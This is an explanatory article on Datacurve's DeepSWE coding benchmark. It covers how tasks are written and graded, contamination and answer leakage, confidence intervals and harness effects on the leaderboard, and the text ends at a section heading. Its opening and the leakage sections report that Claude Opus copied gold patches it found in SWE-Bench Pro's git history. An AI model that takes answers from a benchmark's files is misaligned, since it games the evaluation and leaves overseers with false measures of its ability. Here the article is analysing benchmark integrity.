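# The DeepSWE coding benchmark: GPT-5.5's first place and Claude Opus's use of leaked answers

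## What did Datacurve release, and why did coding benchmarks need replacing?

DeepSWE is a test of how well AI systems write software. The startup Datacurve released it in late May 2026 with 113 programming tasks, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came first, passing on 70% of its attempts. Datacurve also reported that Claude Opus, a model from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, had copied answers it found in the files of SWE-Bench Pro, an older coding benchmark from the company Scale AI. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* put both findings into one headline, which could easily give a hurried reader the false impression that Claude had cheated on DeepSWE.

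### A bug fix, step by step

Suppose a recipe website keeps its code in a repository, a folder for which the program Git records each version. One function converts cooking times to minutes. It correctly returns 45 for "45m", but it returns 30 for "1h 30m" because the programmer forgot about hours. A user files a bug report.

A coding agent is a language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) that works on such a repository by running commands in a loop until it submits a change. The model only produces text, so a program called a harness gives it instructions and tools, runs its commands and returns the output. Here the agent might search for the function, open the file, rewrite two lines, test the function with "1h 30m", get 90 and submit the change. One complete attempt is called a rollout, or trial.

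Then the verifier, a set of automated tests usually hidden from the agent, runs on the changed code. The tests check, for example, that "1h 30m" now gives 90 and that "45m" still gives 45. If every test succeeds, the rollout passes. Benchmark makers also keep a reference solution, a change they know to be correct, which shows that the task is solvable and that the tests accept at least one right answer. An agent that passes on three rollouts out of four has a pass rate of 75% on this task. Leaderboards average this rate over all the tasks and usually label the result pass@1.

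This procedure doesn't check how the agent arrived at its change, so a fix the agent copied earns the same score as one it worked out itself.

### How a merged change becomes a task

Writing tasks like this by hand is slow, but GitHub, where most open-source projects keep their code, already holds a huge number of finished bug fixes. In 2023, Jimenez and colleagues, a group of academic researchers, used these fixes to build SWE-bench, which has 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects. Its successors use the same method, which *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail for Scale AI's version.

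The builders look for two consecutive saved versions ("commits") of a project, where the newer one fixes a bug or adds a feature. They divide the changes into a test patch, which contains the new or altered tests, and a gold patch, which contains everything else and serves as the reference solution. They keep the pair only if the new tests fail on the older version and pass once the gold patch is applied. The agent then receives the older version and a description of the problem. To pass, its change must satisfy the new tests without breaking the old ones.

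In the recipe example, the builders would wait for the site's maintainer to fix the hours bug, restore the repository to its state before the fix, and ask an agent to do the same job. This takes little effort, and the task comes from real development work. But the maintainer wrote those tests to check one particular fix. If that fix introduced a helper function named `split_units`, and a test calls it directly, an agent that solved the problem without such a helper fails. When the verifier rejects a correct solution like this, it is called a false negative. Tests can also be too weak and accept a wrong solution, which is a false positive.

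OpenAI tried to clean up the original SWE-bench set in 2024. Expert software engineers reviewed 1,699 problems, three to each problem, and OpenAI kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Deng and colleagues count 161 of those 500 that need a change of only one or two lines.

Scale AI published SWE-Bench Pro in 2025 as a harder successor, with 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories. It excludes trivial edits, and the average reference solution changes 107 lines across four files. Staff rewrote the problem descriptions, added lists of requirements and, where necessary, specified the function names that the tests expect. In principle, this deals with the `split_units` problem. Of the tasks, 731 are public, 858 are held back to check later whether models have overfitted to the public ones, and 276 come from the private code of startups. When the benchmark appeared, the best model, GPT-5, solved 23.3% of the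 public set.

### Two ways for an answer to get out

Tasks taken from public history have public answers, and this causes two problems that people often run together.

Contamination happens before the test, when a model's training data includes the answers. If the recipe site's repository was in that data, the model may have seen the maintainer's fix, and perhaps the discussion around it, and may reproduce the fix from memory. Answer leakage happens when a model that has never seen the fix can find it during the test, on the internet or in the files. This is easy to overlook with git, because a repository's history can include versions later than the one the agent starts from, and the agent can list them with one command.

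Measures against contamination may do nothing to prevent leakage. To limit contamination, Scale AI drew its public tasks from projects under "copyleft" licences such as the GPL, which require anyone who distributes software built on the code to share it on the same terms. It reasoned that AI companies would keep such code out of their training data. This relies on the companies' legal caution, since any web crawler can still read the code. Using private startup code protects better against contamination. Yet neither measure affects leakage, and according to VentureBeat the SWE-Bench Pro containers (the packaged environments in which agents work) shipped with the full git history, including the gold patch.

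Outsiders can also detect a search through the git history more easily than memorization, because the agent's commands appear in its log, while a model can use a remembered answer without mentioning it.

### Why OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. In February, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported the company's findings on whether the remaining failures were the models' fault.

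OpenAI took the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 runs and had at least six engineers review each one. They found serious faults in 59.4%. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution didn't need. One task from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, has the same fault as the invented `split_units` case, because its tests import a function called `get_annotation` that the problem description never mentions. In another 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour that the description left out. For example, a task from SymPy, a mathematics library, came from a change that fixed three issues, but the description mentioned only one of them. Another 5.1% had other faults.

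OpenAI had picked tasks that a model struggled with, so the 59.4% is not an error rate for the whole benchmark. It still amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500. If those were all unsolvable and the rest were sound, a perfect agent would score roughly 84%, only about three points above the best published score of 80.9%.

Some models passed faulty tasks anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, from the web framework Django, the tests require a parameter named `edit_only` that the description never explicitly asks for. GPT-5.2 mentioned the parameter in its written reasoning and linked it to around the right Django release, which suggests that its training data included the project's later history.

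To see how far this went, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task. All three could reproduce the gold patch or exact details of the problem statement for certain tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a four-line change to the astronomy library Astropy and quoted the programmer's comment above it word for word. GPT-5 had the gold patch and could have given the answer away in its questions, so OpenAI used another model to screen the strong cases for such leaks, and people read the examples it published. The results are good evidence of contamination in models from all three companies, but they don't show which company's models had more of it, because OpenAI published examples and not rates.

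OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. It recommended the public part of SWE-Bench Pro instead, but later withdrew that recommendation. The same interrogation had found fewer and milder cases of contamination in SWE-Bench Pro, and no model had reproduced a complete gold patch word for word. But OpenAI reported no matching audit of SWE-Bench Pro's tests, and it did not discuss what an agent might find in the repository's history. Datacurve criticized the benchmark on those two points three months later.

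### Datacurve and its interests

Datacurve also complained that the leading models' scores on SWE-Bench Pro were too close to tell the models apart, so it commissioned new tasks. Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the results, describes DeepSWE as 113 original tasks across 91 open-source repositories and five programming languages. The task writers never contributed their solutions to the projects, so models could not have memorised a merged fix. The benchmark is unrelated to the coding agent, also named DeepSWE, that Together AI and the Agentica team introduced in *DeepSWE* (July 2025).

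Accounts date the release to either 25 or 26 May 2026, but 25 May is better supported. VentureBeat says it happened on Monday, which was the 25th. The later date probably reflects when people noticed the release. VentureBeat's screenshots are from the afternoon of the 26th, and Latent Space's *DeepSWE* (2026) logged the announcement's appearance on the forum Hacker News at 1:31 a.m. on 27 May, which would be the evening of the 26th in California if the clock was on universal time.

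Serena Ge and Charley Lee, two former computer science students at the University of Waterloo, founded Datacurve in 2024. Ge is a co-author of DeepSWE, and James Shi, one of the company's first engineers, also worked on it. Datacurve's main business is selling data to companies that train models. Software engineers produce this data through a "bounty hunter" system that rewards them for completing coding challenges, according to University of Waterloo's *CS-led startup secures $17.7M to transform AI training data* (2025). Shi (2026) explained in *DeepSWE*, a conference talk, that the DeepSWE tasks came from the same contributor platform.

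In October 2025 Datacurve raised $15 million in a round led by the venture firm Chemistry. Datacurve's law firm, WSGR, lists employees of DeepMind, Vercel, Anthropic and OpenAI among the participants. People at three of the labs whose models DeepSWE ranks therefore have a financial stake in Datacurve, though the labs themselves are not on that list.

It is harder to establish whether any of those labs is also a customer. AI Engineer's *Datacurve*, a profile by the organisers of the conference where Shi spoke, mentions multimillion-dollar contracts with AI labs but doesn't name the labs. TBPN Digest's *DataCurve's 18-year-old founder raises $15M Series A to supply high-skill coding data* (2025) says only that the first customer was "FAANG-tier", meaning of the rank of Facebook, Amazon, Apple, Netflix or Google. One company directory, PromptLoop's *What Does Datacurve Do?*, names OpenAI and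 Google DeepMind, but it gives no source, and no firmer evidence supports it. At least one ranked lab probably pays Datacurve, because few companies buy this kind of data. Sacra's *Datacurve*, a market-research profile, lists heavy dependence on a small number of frontier labs among the company's risks. Without the customers' names, outsiders can't check whether the ranking favours one of them.

Datacurve's other interests are public. It competes with Scale AI, which made SWE-Bench Pro, and *Datacurve raises $15 million to take on Scale AI* (Brandom, 2025) presented the funding round as part of that competition. It also gains from tests that expose models' weaknesses because, according to Sacra, it uses private benchmarks to find what a model does badly and then sells the data to fix it. Shi presented DeepSWE as one of the company's attempts to learn what makes data good and to show that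 its own data improves models.

This gives Datacurve a reason to want SWE-Bench Pro to look bad, but no evident reason to prefer GPT-5.5 to Claude Opus. That motive could affect both its criticism of the grading and its report of copied answers, since leaving answers in a benchmark's files also reflects badly on the benchmark's maker. Scale AI has an interest too, since it sells evaluation services to the labs whose models it ranks, as VentureBeat points out. Datacurve did publish its tasks, its harness and the logs of its agents' attempts, so other people can check much of what it reported.

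## How is a DeepSWE task written, run and graded?

One of the tasks Datacurve published is to add a feature to SuperJSON, an open-source TypeScript library. Programs often exchange data as JSON, a text format that can't directly represent some common JavaScript values, such as dates. SuperJSON converts those values to JSON and restores them when the JSON is read back. It can already do this for errors, the objects that JavaScript programs create when something goes wrong. An error usually comes with a stack trace, which lists the function calls that led to it, with file names and line numbers. The new feature must let programmers choose how much of the trace SuperJSON keeps and what it hides.

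### Writing the instruction

Datacurve asks people to invent the change each task calls for. SWE-Bench Pro instead starts from a finished change and adds a description of the problem afterwards. Datacurve's contributors use a platform named Shipped, where software engineers write challenges and compete with one another. Shi says they are often maintainers or core contributors of the projects in their tasks, so they should know which features a project might want and what its code normally looks like. Each task needs an instruction, a reference solution and a set of tests.

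The documentation for EvalScope, a tool for running AI benchmarks, uses the SuperJSON instruction as its example. The agent must add a new option, `errorStack`, to the library. If a programmer omits the option, errors must behave as before. The instruction lists settings such as `maxStackLines` and `redactPaths`, and specifies that the function `normalizeErrorStackOptions` must return `undefined` when its input isn't an object. It ends with a direction to read the library's existing code for errors before writing anything.

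The SuperJSON prompt is quite detailed, at about 4,000 characters. DeepSWE prompts average 2,158 characters, and the shortest has 471. SWE-Bench Pro's prompts are longer, averaging more than 4,500. According to Shi, Datacurve wants its prompts to read like an assignment to another engineer, with a goal and no to-do list. But the SuperJSON prompt prescribes at least one function, and Shi concedes that some prompts steer the agent towards a method because it might otherwise make no progress. A Hacker News commenter who looked through several tasks thought they seemed legitimate but "somewhat contrived" compared with what people usually ask of a coding agent.

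### The task folder

Datacurve stores the task in the Harbor format, a standard folder layout for tests of AI agents. Datacurve's readme describes five items.

| Item | Contents | Use |
|---|---|---|
| `instruction.md` | The request | The agent reads it |
| `task.toml` | Repository, starting commit, language, container image, resource limits | Sets up the run |
| `environment/` | A Dockerfile, which is a recipe for building the container | Replaces the ready-made image if that is unavailable |
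| `tests/` | A script, `test.sh`, and the hidden tests, `test.patch` | The verifier runs them after the agent has finished |
| `solution/` | The reference solution | Human and AI reviewers read it |

Every agent starts from the same commit of SuperJSON, a version without the `errorStack` option. The container image holds that version and the software it needs to run.

Grading does not use the reference solution. An agent's code passes if the tests succeed, even if it looks completely different from that solution.

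### Ninety minutes without the internet

A program named Pier starts the container, lets the agent work and then runs the verifier. For the leaderboard, Datacurve ran the tasks on Modal, a cloud computing service. It used the same harness, mini-swe-agent, for every model so that the scores would mainly reflect the models. *The DeepSWE Scenario Catalog*, an outside guide to all 113 tasks, gives the limits as two processors, 8 GB of memory and 90 minutes for the agent.

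In the SuperJSON task, an agent would typically search for the code that handles errors, add the new option, and run the project's existing tests to see whether anything broke. It may also write its own tests, which DeepSWE neither asks for nor discourages. SWE-Bench Pro's standard prompt, by contrast, tells agents that the tests are already taken care of.

Datacurve built Pier from Harbor's software because Harbor's network block was too strict for some agents. When a task forbids internet access, Harbor blocks all outgoing traffic, including requests to the language model. An agent that runs inside the container, such as the command-line program Claude Code, then can't work. Pier lets each agent contact a short list of addresses and blocks everything else.

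The time limit can decide whether a task counts as passed. In June 2026 an outside tester ran MiniMax-M3, a model from the Chinese company MiniMax, once on each task and published the results as *MiniMax-M3 on DeepSWE*. The model passed 15 tasks within 90 minutes. It passed four more after working longer, but the tester left those out of the main score.

### The verdict

After the agent submits its change, the verifier adds the hidden tests to the repository and runs them together with the project's own tests. According to the catalog, the median is 38 new tests per task, with a range from 1 to 192.

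DeepSWE gives no partial credit, so MiniMax-M3's SuperJSON solution scored zero despite passing 63% of the new tests. The model's median failed attempt passed 79% of the new tests, and 35 of its 94 failures passed at least 90%. Eight failed because they broke the project's existing tests. According to Epoch AI, an attempt also fails if the agent runs out of time or exceeds the amount of text the model can handle, but errors on the model provider's side don't count.

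A good argument for grading this way is that a maintainer wouldn't normally merge a feature that works in 63% of cases. But it also means one unfair test can fail a correct solution. If each of 38 tests independently had a 1% chance of wrongly rejecting a correct solution, that solution would pass all 38 only 68% of the time. A benchmark with large test suites and all-or-nothing scoring therefore needs very fair tests.

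### Testing what the code does

According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* (2026), tests that require unstated details, like the one that calls `split_units`, are among SWE-Bench Pro's main faults. Datacurve tries to avoid this by testing observable behaviour, meaning what the code does when another program uses it.

In the recipe example, `split_units` might break a cooking time into numbers and units for the public function `to_minutes`. Here are two possible tests:

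```python
# Requires the maintainer's private helper
from recipes import split_units

def test_split_units():
    assert split_units("1h 30m") == [(1, "h"), (30, "m")]
```

```python
# Requires only the correct result
from recipes import to_minutes

def test_to_minutes():
    assert to_minutes("1h 30m") == 90
    assert to_minutes("45m") == 45
```

An agent could instead find the number before "h", multiply it by 60 and add the number before "m". The second test accepts this solution, while the first fails at the import, before it checks any calculation.

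Tests of behaviour can still be too weak. A version of `to_minutes` that contained only the two expected answers would pass the second test, and further inputs, such as "2h" or "1h 5m", would be needed to expose it. This is a good reason to have dozens of tests for a large feature. The catalog lists 17 tasks with five or fewer new tests. A wrong solution may be more likely to pass these, although a single test can contain many checks.

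Behavioural tests also have to call the code by name. An agent could find `to_minutes` in the repository because it already existed, but most DeepSWE tasks ask for something new, and the agent can't guess what the hidden tests will call it. The instruction therefore has to provide the name, as the SuperJSON prompt does with `errorStack`. This is probably also why that prompt specifies `normalizeErrorStackOptions`. Naming the function makes it fair for a test to call it, but gives the agent less freedom in designing the feature. According to the readme, the verifier accepts correct solutions "regardless of internal symbol names or structure", but this can only be true of the names and structures that the prompt leaves open.

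Shi would like to combine tests with an LLM judge, a language model that assesses whether the submitted work solves the task. A judge could accept a correct feature under an unexpected name, so the prompts could specify less. The judge would make mistakes too, and Datacurve hasn't adopted it for scoring.

None of these tests measures how well the code is written. Another Hacker News commenter pointed out that the verifier doesn't check maintainability, which many programmers consider a weakness of current models. If a SuperJSON solution works but makes the library much harder to change, it still passes, just as a clean one would.

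### Choosing the projects

Datacurve chose actively developed projects that had more than 500 stars from GitHub users (a rough measure of popularity) and a permissive licence, which lets others reuse the code under few conditions. Experts also judged whether people use each project and whether it could support realistic tasks.

Of the 91 repositories, 75 supply one task each, and the largest contributor, the game-state library koota, supplies five. SWE-Bench Pro averages about 45 tasks per repository, so familiarity with one project gives a model a bigger advantage there. DeepSWE has 35 tasks in TypeScript and 34 each in Go and Python, but only five each in JavaScript and Rust. Each Rust task is worth 20 percentage points of a model's Rust score, which makes comparisons in that language almost meaningless.

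DeepSWE's tasks also require much more code than SWE-Bench Pro's. Datacurve says DeepSWE's reference solutions average 668 lines, compared with 120 for SWE-Bench Pro's. SWE-Bench Pro's reference solutions touch four files on average, so Datacurve exaggerates when it calls those tasks "single-file changes". Agents working on DeepSWE change seven files on average, according to Shi.

A task can require more code without being a harder problem. The SuperJSON feature is mostly separate settings, each of which may be fairly simple. But the agent passes only if it gets all of them right, so having more of them still makes failure more likely.

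### Checking the tasks

Datacurve ran each verifier three times to find unstable tests, which can pass on one run and fail on the next with the same code. Tests that depend on timing often do this. Datacurve also checked for regressions, meaning existing features that stop working after a change.

Three runs will usually expose a test that fails half the time. A test that fails once in ten runs is harder to catch, because it has a 73% chance of passing three times in a row. Datacurve had to remove unstable tests from some tasks for version 1.1, which it released in June.

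The review also covered the prompts and the content of the tests. By Datacurve's standards, a prompt should describe work the project might merge and state the goal without dictating every step. The tests should check only behaviour the prompt describes and accept any design that produces it. Whether a task meets these standards is partly a matter of judgement. The SuperJSON prompt seems to do better on precision than on leaving the steps to the agent.

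Datacurve published the reference solutions, so outsiders can repeat the important check that each one passes its task's verifier. Kim (2026), in *Auditing DeepSWE*, applied each solution to its repository and ran the verifier. The check uses no language model, and running it on the whole benchmark took less than an hour and cost under a dollar. Four solutions failed, but Kim couldn't tell from this whether the tasks had been faulty from the start or their environments had changed since.

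### Keeping the answers from the models

Datacurve protects against contamination mainly by using new tasks with unmerged solutions. Models' training data probably includes some of SuperJSON's code, since it is public and its licence permits reuse, but it should not include an implementation of `errorStack`. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* mistakenly credits the protection to private code, but all 91 repositories are public.

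It is hard to prove that nobody had built or discussed a similar feature before. Kim checked one task, which asks for a function named `matchEach` in the library ts-pattern, and found no trace of it in the project's code, proposed changes or issue reports. One task out of 113 can't establish much about the rest. Datacurve's *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026) reports a wider search of the original repositories, which found no implementations similar to the benchmark's tasks as of 5 June. This is better evidence, although Datacurve made the benchmark and the result depends on what it counted as similar.

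Datacurve tries to prevent answer leakage by blocking network access and using what its launch post describes as a shallow clone, a copy of a repository that leaves out most of its history. If the copy ends at the starting commit, an agent that searches the git history can't find any later version. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes similar precautions for Epoch's own runs of that benchmark, with no network access and no git history from after the original bug report. These precautions matter more for SWE-bench Verified because the later history contains the actual answers.

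It isn't clear that the shallow clone worked as described. In its post on version 1.1, Datacurve discusses the concern that an agent in the earlier environment could have used `git log` to find a similar feature if the project had merged one. An agent would have found nothing in a copy that ended at the starting commit, so some of the original containers may have held more history than Datacurve intended. The search of the original repositories suggests that this history contained no answers. Writing new tasks therefore protected version 1.0 against leakage as well as contamination. Version 1.1 deletes the later history.

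### What publication changes

Datacurve published the tasks, hidden tests and reference solutions on GitHub. A model whose training data ends before the release in late May 2026 can't have learned the answers from there. A later model might have, if its developer deliberately trained on the benchmark or a web crawler picked up the files. Another commenter on Hacker News said the "contamination free" label works only for the initial release.

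Developers can try to filter the benchmark out of their training data, but removing the `solution/` folders would not be enough, because Datacurve also published the logs of its agents' attempts, which contain many other working solutions to the same tasks. Outsiders will find it hard to tell whether a developer has filtered out all of this. Scale AI can compare a model's results on SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks with its results on the 858 it held back, and a large gap would be a warning sign. No such comparison is possible for DeepSWE, because all 113 of its tasks are public.

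Publication also makes the network block more important, because an agent with internet access could now download a solution to the SuperJSON task from GitHub. Before the release, it would have found none. Anyone who runs DeepSWE with an open connection therefore has to check the logs for such downloads.

Datacurve could have avoided these problems by keeping the tasks secret, but then Kim couldn't have found the four failing reference solutions, and nobody outside the company could examine a disputed verdict. Replacing the tasks from time to time would preserve both advantages, but it would be expensive because people have to write each new feature and its tests by hand.

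### What the tasks leave out

Datacurve acknowledges that DeepSWE has no tasks in C++ or Java, two of the most widely used programming languages, and that it covers only open-source code. Companies often have internal tools and unwritten conventions that a model can't have seen in training, so an agent that does well on SuperJSON may do worse on a private codebase. SWE-Bench Pro partly addresses this with 276 tasks from startups.

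The tasks also cover a narrow range of work. In the catalog, 106 of the 113 tasks are for new features, three are for improvements to existing ones, and four are for bug fixes. Shi attributes this to the focus on long tasks and says that bug localization (finding the part of the code that causes a fault) and refactoring (reorganizing code without changing what it does) are underrepresented. A benchmark that favors large solutions will tend to miss bugs that can take a programmer a day to find but only one changed line to fix.

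Refactoring is difficult to include for a different reason. A successful refactoring leaves the program's behaviour unchanged, so an agent that did nothing should also pass tests of behaviour. Datacurve would need another way to grade these tasks, perhaps the LLM judge that Shi has in mind, and would then have to show that the judge can tell good code from bad.

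## How far ahead was GPT-5.5, and did the lead last?

When Datacurve released DeepSWE, GPT-5.5 ranked first, passing on 70% of its attempts. OpenAI's older GPT-5.4 came second with 56%, 14 points behind. VentureBeat reported a 16-point lead because it compared GPT-5.5 with Claude Opus 4.7, the best model from another company. The scores below come from the launch leaderboard in Datacurve's *DeepSWE Measuring frontier coding agents*, except for Claude Haiku 4.5's, which VentureBeat reported.

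| Model | Developer | Reasoning effort | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | xhigh | 70% ± 4 |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | xhigh | 56% ± 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | max | 54% ± 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | high | 32% ± 4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Google | medium | 28% ± 4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | OpenAI | xhigh | 24% ± 4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot AI | not listed | 24% ± 4 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | Xiaomi | not listed | 19% ± 4 |
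| GLM-5.1 | Z.ai | not listed | 18% ± 4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | not listed | 10% ± 3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | not listed | 8% ± 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Google | not listed | 5% ± 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | not listed | 0% |

Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it acts. Each company names its own levels, so "high" at Anthropic and "high" at OpenAI may not mean the same amount of thinking.

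Scores fall by 22 points between third and fourth place, and Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, solved no tasks, though it had scored 39% on SWE-Bench Pro. VentureBeat took this as a sign that models of its class had done too well on older, possibly contaminated tests. That may be part of the reason, but a simpler explanation is that DeepSWE tasks are large and earn no partial credit. A small model can often manage a change to a few files, but a DeepSWE task usually requires changes to seven.

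The models' scores spanned 70 points on DeepSWE and only 30 on SWE-Bench Pro, and Datacurve presented this wider spread as DeepSWE's main advantage. But much of the extra spread comes from weak models dropping towards zero, which doesn't help anyone choose between the best ones.

### How much could chance explain?

Datacurve ran every model four times on all 113 tasks, which makes 452 attempts. The standard formula for a 95% confidence interval then gives, for GPT-5.5:

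1.96 × √(0.70 × 0.30 / 452) = 0.042, or about 4 points either way.

Datacurve almost certainly used this formula, since it also reproduces the other intervals in the launch table. It treats the 452 attempts as independent, even though four attempts at the same task tend to end the same way.

Suppose a model always passes 79 of the tasks and always fails the other 34. It scores 70% every time Datacurve runs it, so its score on these 113 tasks has no uncertainty. But if Datacurve's contributors had written 113 different tasks, the model might have passed more or fewer of them. Repeating the runs doesn't reduce that uncertainty, so the sample size in the formula should be 113 rather than 452, which gives about 8 points either way.

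Real models fall somewhere between the coin and the all-or-nothing model. The variance of a score (the square of its standard error) is

(variance between tasks + average variance within a task ÷ 4) ÷ 113.

If all tasks were equally hard for GPT-5.5, the first term would be zero and the interval would be ±4.2 points. If GPT-5.5 always solved some tasks and always failed the others, the second term would be zero and the interval would be ±8.4 points. The ±8.4 figure is therefore conservative.

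The same conservative calculation gives a margin of about 12 points either way for the difference between GPT-5.5's 70% and Opus 4.7's 54%, so GPT-5.5's lead could be anywhere from 4 to 28 points. Its 14-point lead over GPT-5.4 is only slightly larger than the 12-point margin. GPT-5.4's two-point lead over Opus 4.7 is too small to show which of the two is better.

These margins for differences are also too wide because they are calculated as if the two models had attempted different tasks, when both attempted the same 113. A set with many hard tasks would have lowered both scores and left the gap much the same. The better method is to subtract one model's pass rate from the other's on each task and measure how much the 113 differences vary. If the two models' results had a correlation of 0.5, the margin would shrink from 12 points to about 9. Datacurve published every attempt, so anyone can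 do the exact calculation.

GPT-5.5 was therefore very probably the best of the launch models at tasks of this kind, though the benchmark isn't precise enough to put its lead at exactly 16 points. Nearly all the tasks ask for new features, so the results don't cover other kinds of programming.

### The lead depended on effort

GPT-5.5 reached 70% only at xhigh, its highest setting. According to Datacurve, it scored 62% at high and 48% at medium in the same version of the benchmark. The 22-point gap between xhigh and medium is larger than GPT-5.5's lead over Opus 4.7.

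Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, which Datacurve added within weeks of the launch, was level with GPT-5.5 at medium reasoning effort but improved less at higher settings. It scored 47% at medium, 51% at high and 58% at both xhigh and max.

Datacurve's chart also marks each model's default effort setting, which is medium for GPT-5.5 and high for Opus 4.8. At those settings Opus 4.8 led by 51% to 48%, so programmers who kept the defaults had no reason, on this evidence, to prefer GPT-5.5.

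In Datacurve's June rerun, GPT-5.5 at xhigh wrote an average of 46,000 output tokens per attempt (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word), while Opus 4.8 at max wrote 135,000. GPT-5.5 therefore didn't win by being allowed to do more work. Comparing each model at its best setting is a fair test of what it can do, but the results don't carry over to cheaper settings.

Some of the launch scores also come from lower effort settings than others. Datacurve listed Gemini 3.5 Flash at medium effort, and its 28% might have been considerably higher at a higher setting, so the table doesn't reliably show how Google's models compared with the rest.

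### Is the harness neutral?

All of these scores come from mini-swe-agent, a deliberately minimal harness whose only tool is bash, the command line found on most Linux computers. To fix two lines in the recipe website, an agent has to write a shell command that rewrites them.

Programmers mostly use coding agents in richer harnesses that the AI companies build for their own models, such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. As VentureBeat points out, each family of models was also trained with its own editing tool, `apply_patch` for GPT and `str_replace_based_edit_tool` for Claude, but mini-swe-agent offers neither.

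A harness that every model shares can still suit one model better than another. Datacurve compared mini-swe-agent with other harnesses in a pilot, but on only 10 tasks. Each task was worth 10 points, so Datacurve could have missed an advantage as large as GPT-5.5's entire lead.

Better evidence comes from the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. Its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* compares several GPT models' scores in Codex and in Terminus-2, another harness that offers only a command line. GPT-5.4 scored 54.7% in Codex and 50.5% in Terminus-2. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini scored 50.7% and 38.3%, and the older GPT-5 scored 25 points lower in Terminus-2 than in Codex. The Claude models lost little or nothing in Terminus-2. Opus 4.5 scored 51.4%, against the 51.6% Anthropic had reported, and Opus 4.6 scored 56.7%, against a reported 53.4%.

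Vals AI, a company that tests models, found that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88.6% on the older SWE-bench Verified in mini-swe-agent and 85.8% in Claude Code. The difference is small enough to be chance, and the Claude Code run cost about a third as much per task, which suggests that the settings differed too. Still, the comparison provides no evidence that mini-swe-agent lowers Claude's score.

So a bare harness probably favours Anthropic's models. The evidence is indirect, since CAIS tested a different harness, a different benchmark and slightly older models, but it makes the harness an unlikely explanation for GPT-5.5's first place. GPT-5.5 might even have led by more if every model had run in its own maker's harness.

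### The June rerun

Datacurve released version 1.1 of DeepSWE in June, with the same tasks but a cleaner grading setup, and retested the leading models. GPT-5.5 fell from 70% to 67%, and Opus 4.8 rose from 58% to 59%, which cut the gap from 12 points to 8. Claude Fable 5, a new and more expensive model from Anthropic, scored 70%, so GPT-5.5 had lost first place by 14 June, less than three weeks after the launch.

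Fable 5's three-point lead is well within the margin of error, so it is better described as tied for first. A US government directive suspended access to the model partway through its run, and 73 of its 2,260 attempts never finished. Datacurve left these out of the pass rate. If they were spread evenly over Fable 5's five effort levels, counting them all as failures would lower its 70% pass rate by only about two points.

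Scores for most of the ten configurations that Datacurve ran in both versions changed by less than four points, but GPT-5.5 at medium gained six and Gemini 3.5 Flash gained nine. At their default settings, GPT-5.5 now scores 54% and Opus 4.8 scores 52%, so Claude's small lead at default effort also disappeared.

The table shows the leaderboard after Datacurve's *DeepSWE Benchmark updated with GLM 5.2 and updated results for other models* (2026) added GLM 5.2, a Chinese model, on 20 June. The costs per pass are calculated by dividing the average cost of an attempt by the pass rate.

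| Model and effort | Pass rate | Cost per attempt | Cost per pass | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, max | 70% ± 4 | $21.63 | $31 | 119,000 |
| GPT-5.5, xhigh | 67% ± 6 | $7.23 | $11 | 46,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, max | 59% ± 2 | $13.22 | $22 | 135,000 |
| GPT-5.4, xhigh | 52% ± 2 | $5.65 | $11 | 71,000 |
| GLM-5.2, max | 44% ± 2 | $3.92 | $9 | 78,000 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, medium | 37% ± 2 | $7.34 | $20 | 276,000 |
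| Kimi K2.7 Code | 31% ± 1 | $2.82 | $9 | 59,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 30% ± 4 | $5.52 | $18 | 76,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 12% ± 2 | $9.48 | $79 | 196,000 |

The plus-or-minus figures here mean something different from those at launch. The launch formula would give Opus 4.8 an interval of about ±4.5 points, more than twice the ±2 that Datacurve lists. Epoch AI, which copies these intervals into its own data, calls them "run-to-run", so they apparently describe how much the score varied between the four passes. Four passes are too few to measure that variation well, so the ±6 for GPT-5.5 and the ±1 for Kimi K2.7 Code may be largely due to chance. Neither figure includes the uncertainty from having only 113 tasks.

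GPT-5.5 kept a clear cost advantage. It tied with Fable 5 at a third of the price and beat Opus 4.8 at a little over half the price. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.7 Code were slightly cheaper per pass, but they failed more than half the time, and that figure doesn't include the time someone has to spend finding the failures.

At launch, VentureBeat suggested that GPT-5.4 might be the best value, with a median cost of $3.30 per attempt compared with $5.80 for GPT-5.5. In the June averages, the two models cost the same per pass. The medians and averages differ so much partly because a few very long attempts can raise the average without changing the median.

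Models that used more tokens didn't reliably get better results. Gemini 3.5 Flash generated six times as many tokens as GPT-5.5 and passed far less often. Within a single model, extra effort did help, as the rise from 48% to 70% shows.

These prices also affect who can check the ranking. Four full runs of GPT-5.5 at xhigh cost about $3,300 at the June average, and four of Fable 5 at max cost about $9,800. According to an unofficial tally in *DeepSWE Benchmark Report*, by the GitHub user phly95, 13,424 attempts under version 1.0 cost $64,697 in total. A company that sells to AI labs can afford that more easily than a university group can, which may be why most people who examined DeepSWE reread Datacurve's logs instead of running the benchmark themselves.

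### Other tests ranked the models differently

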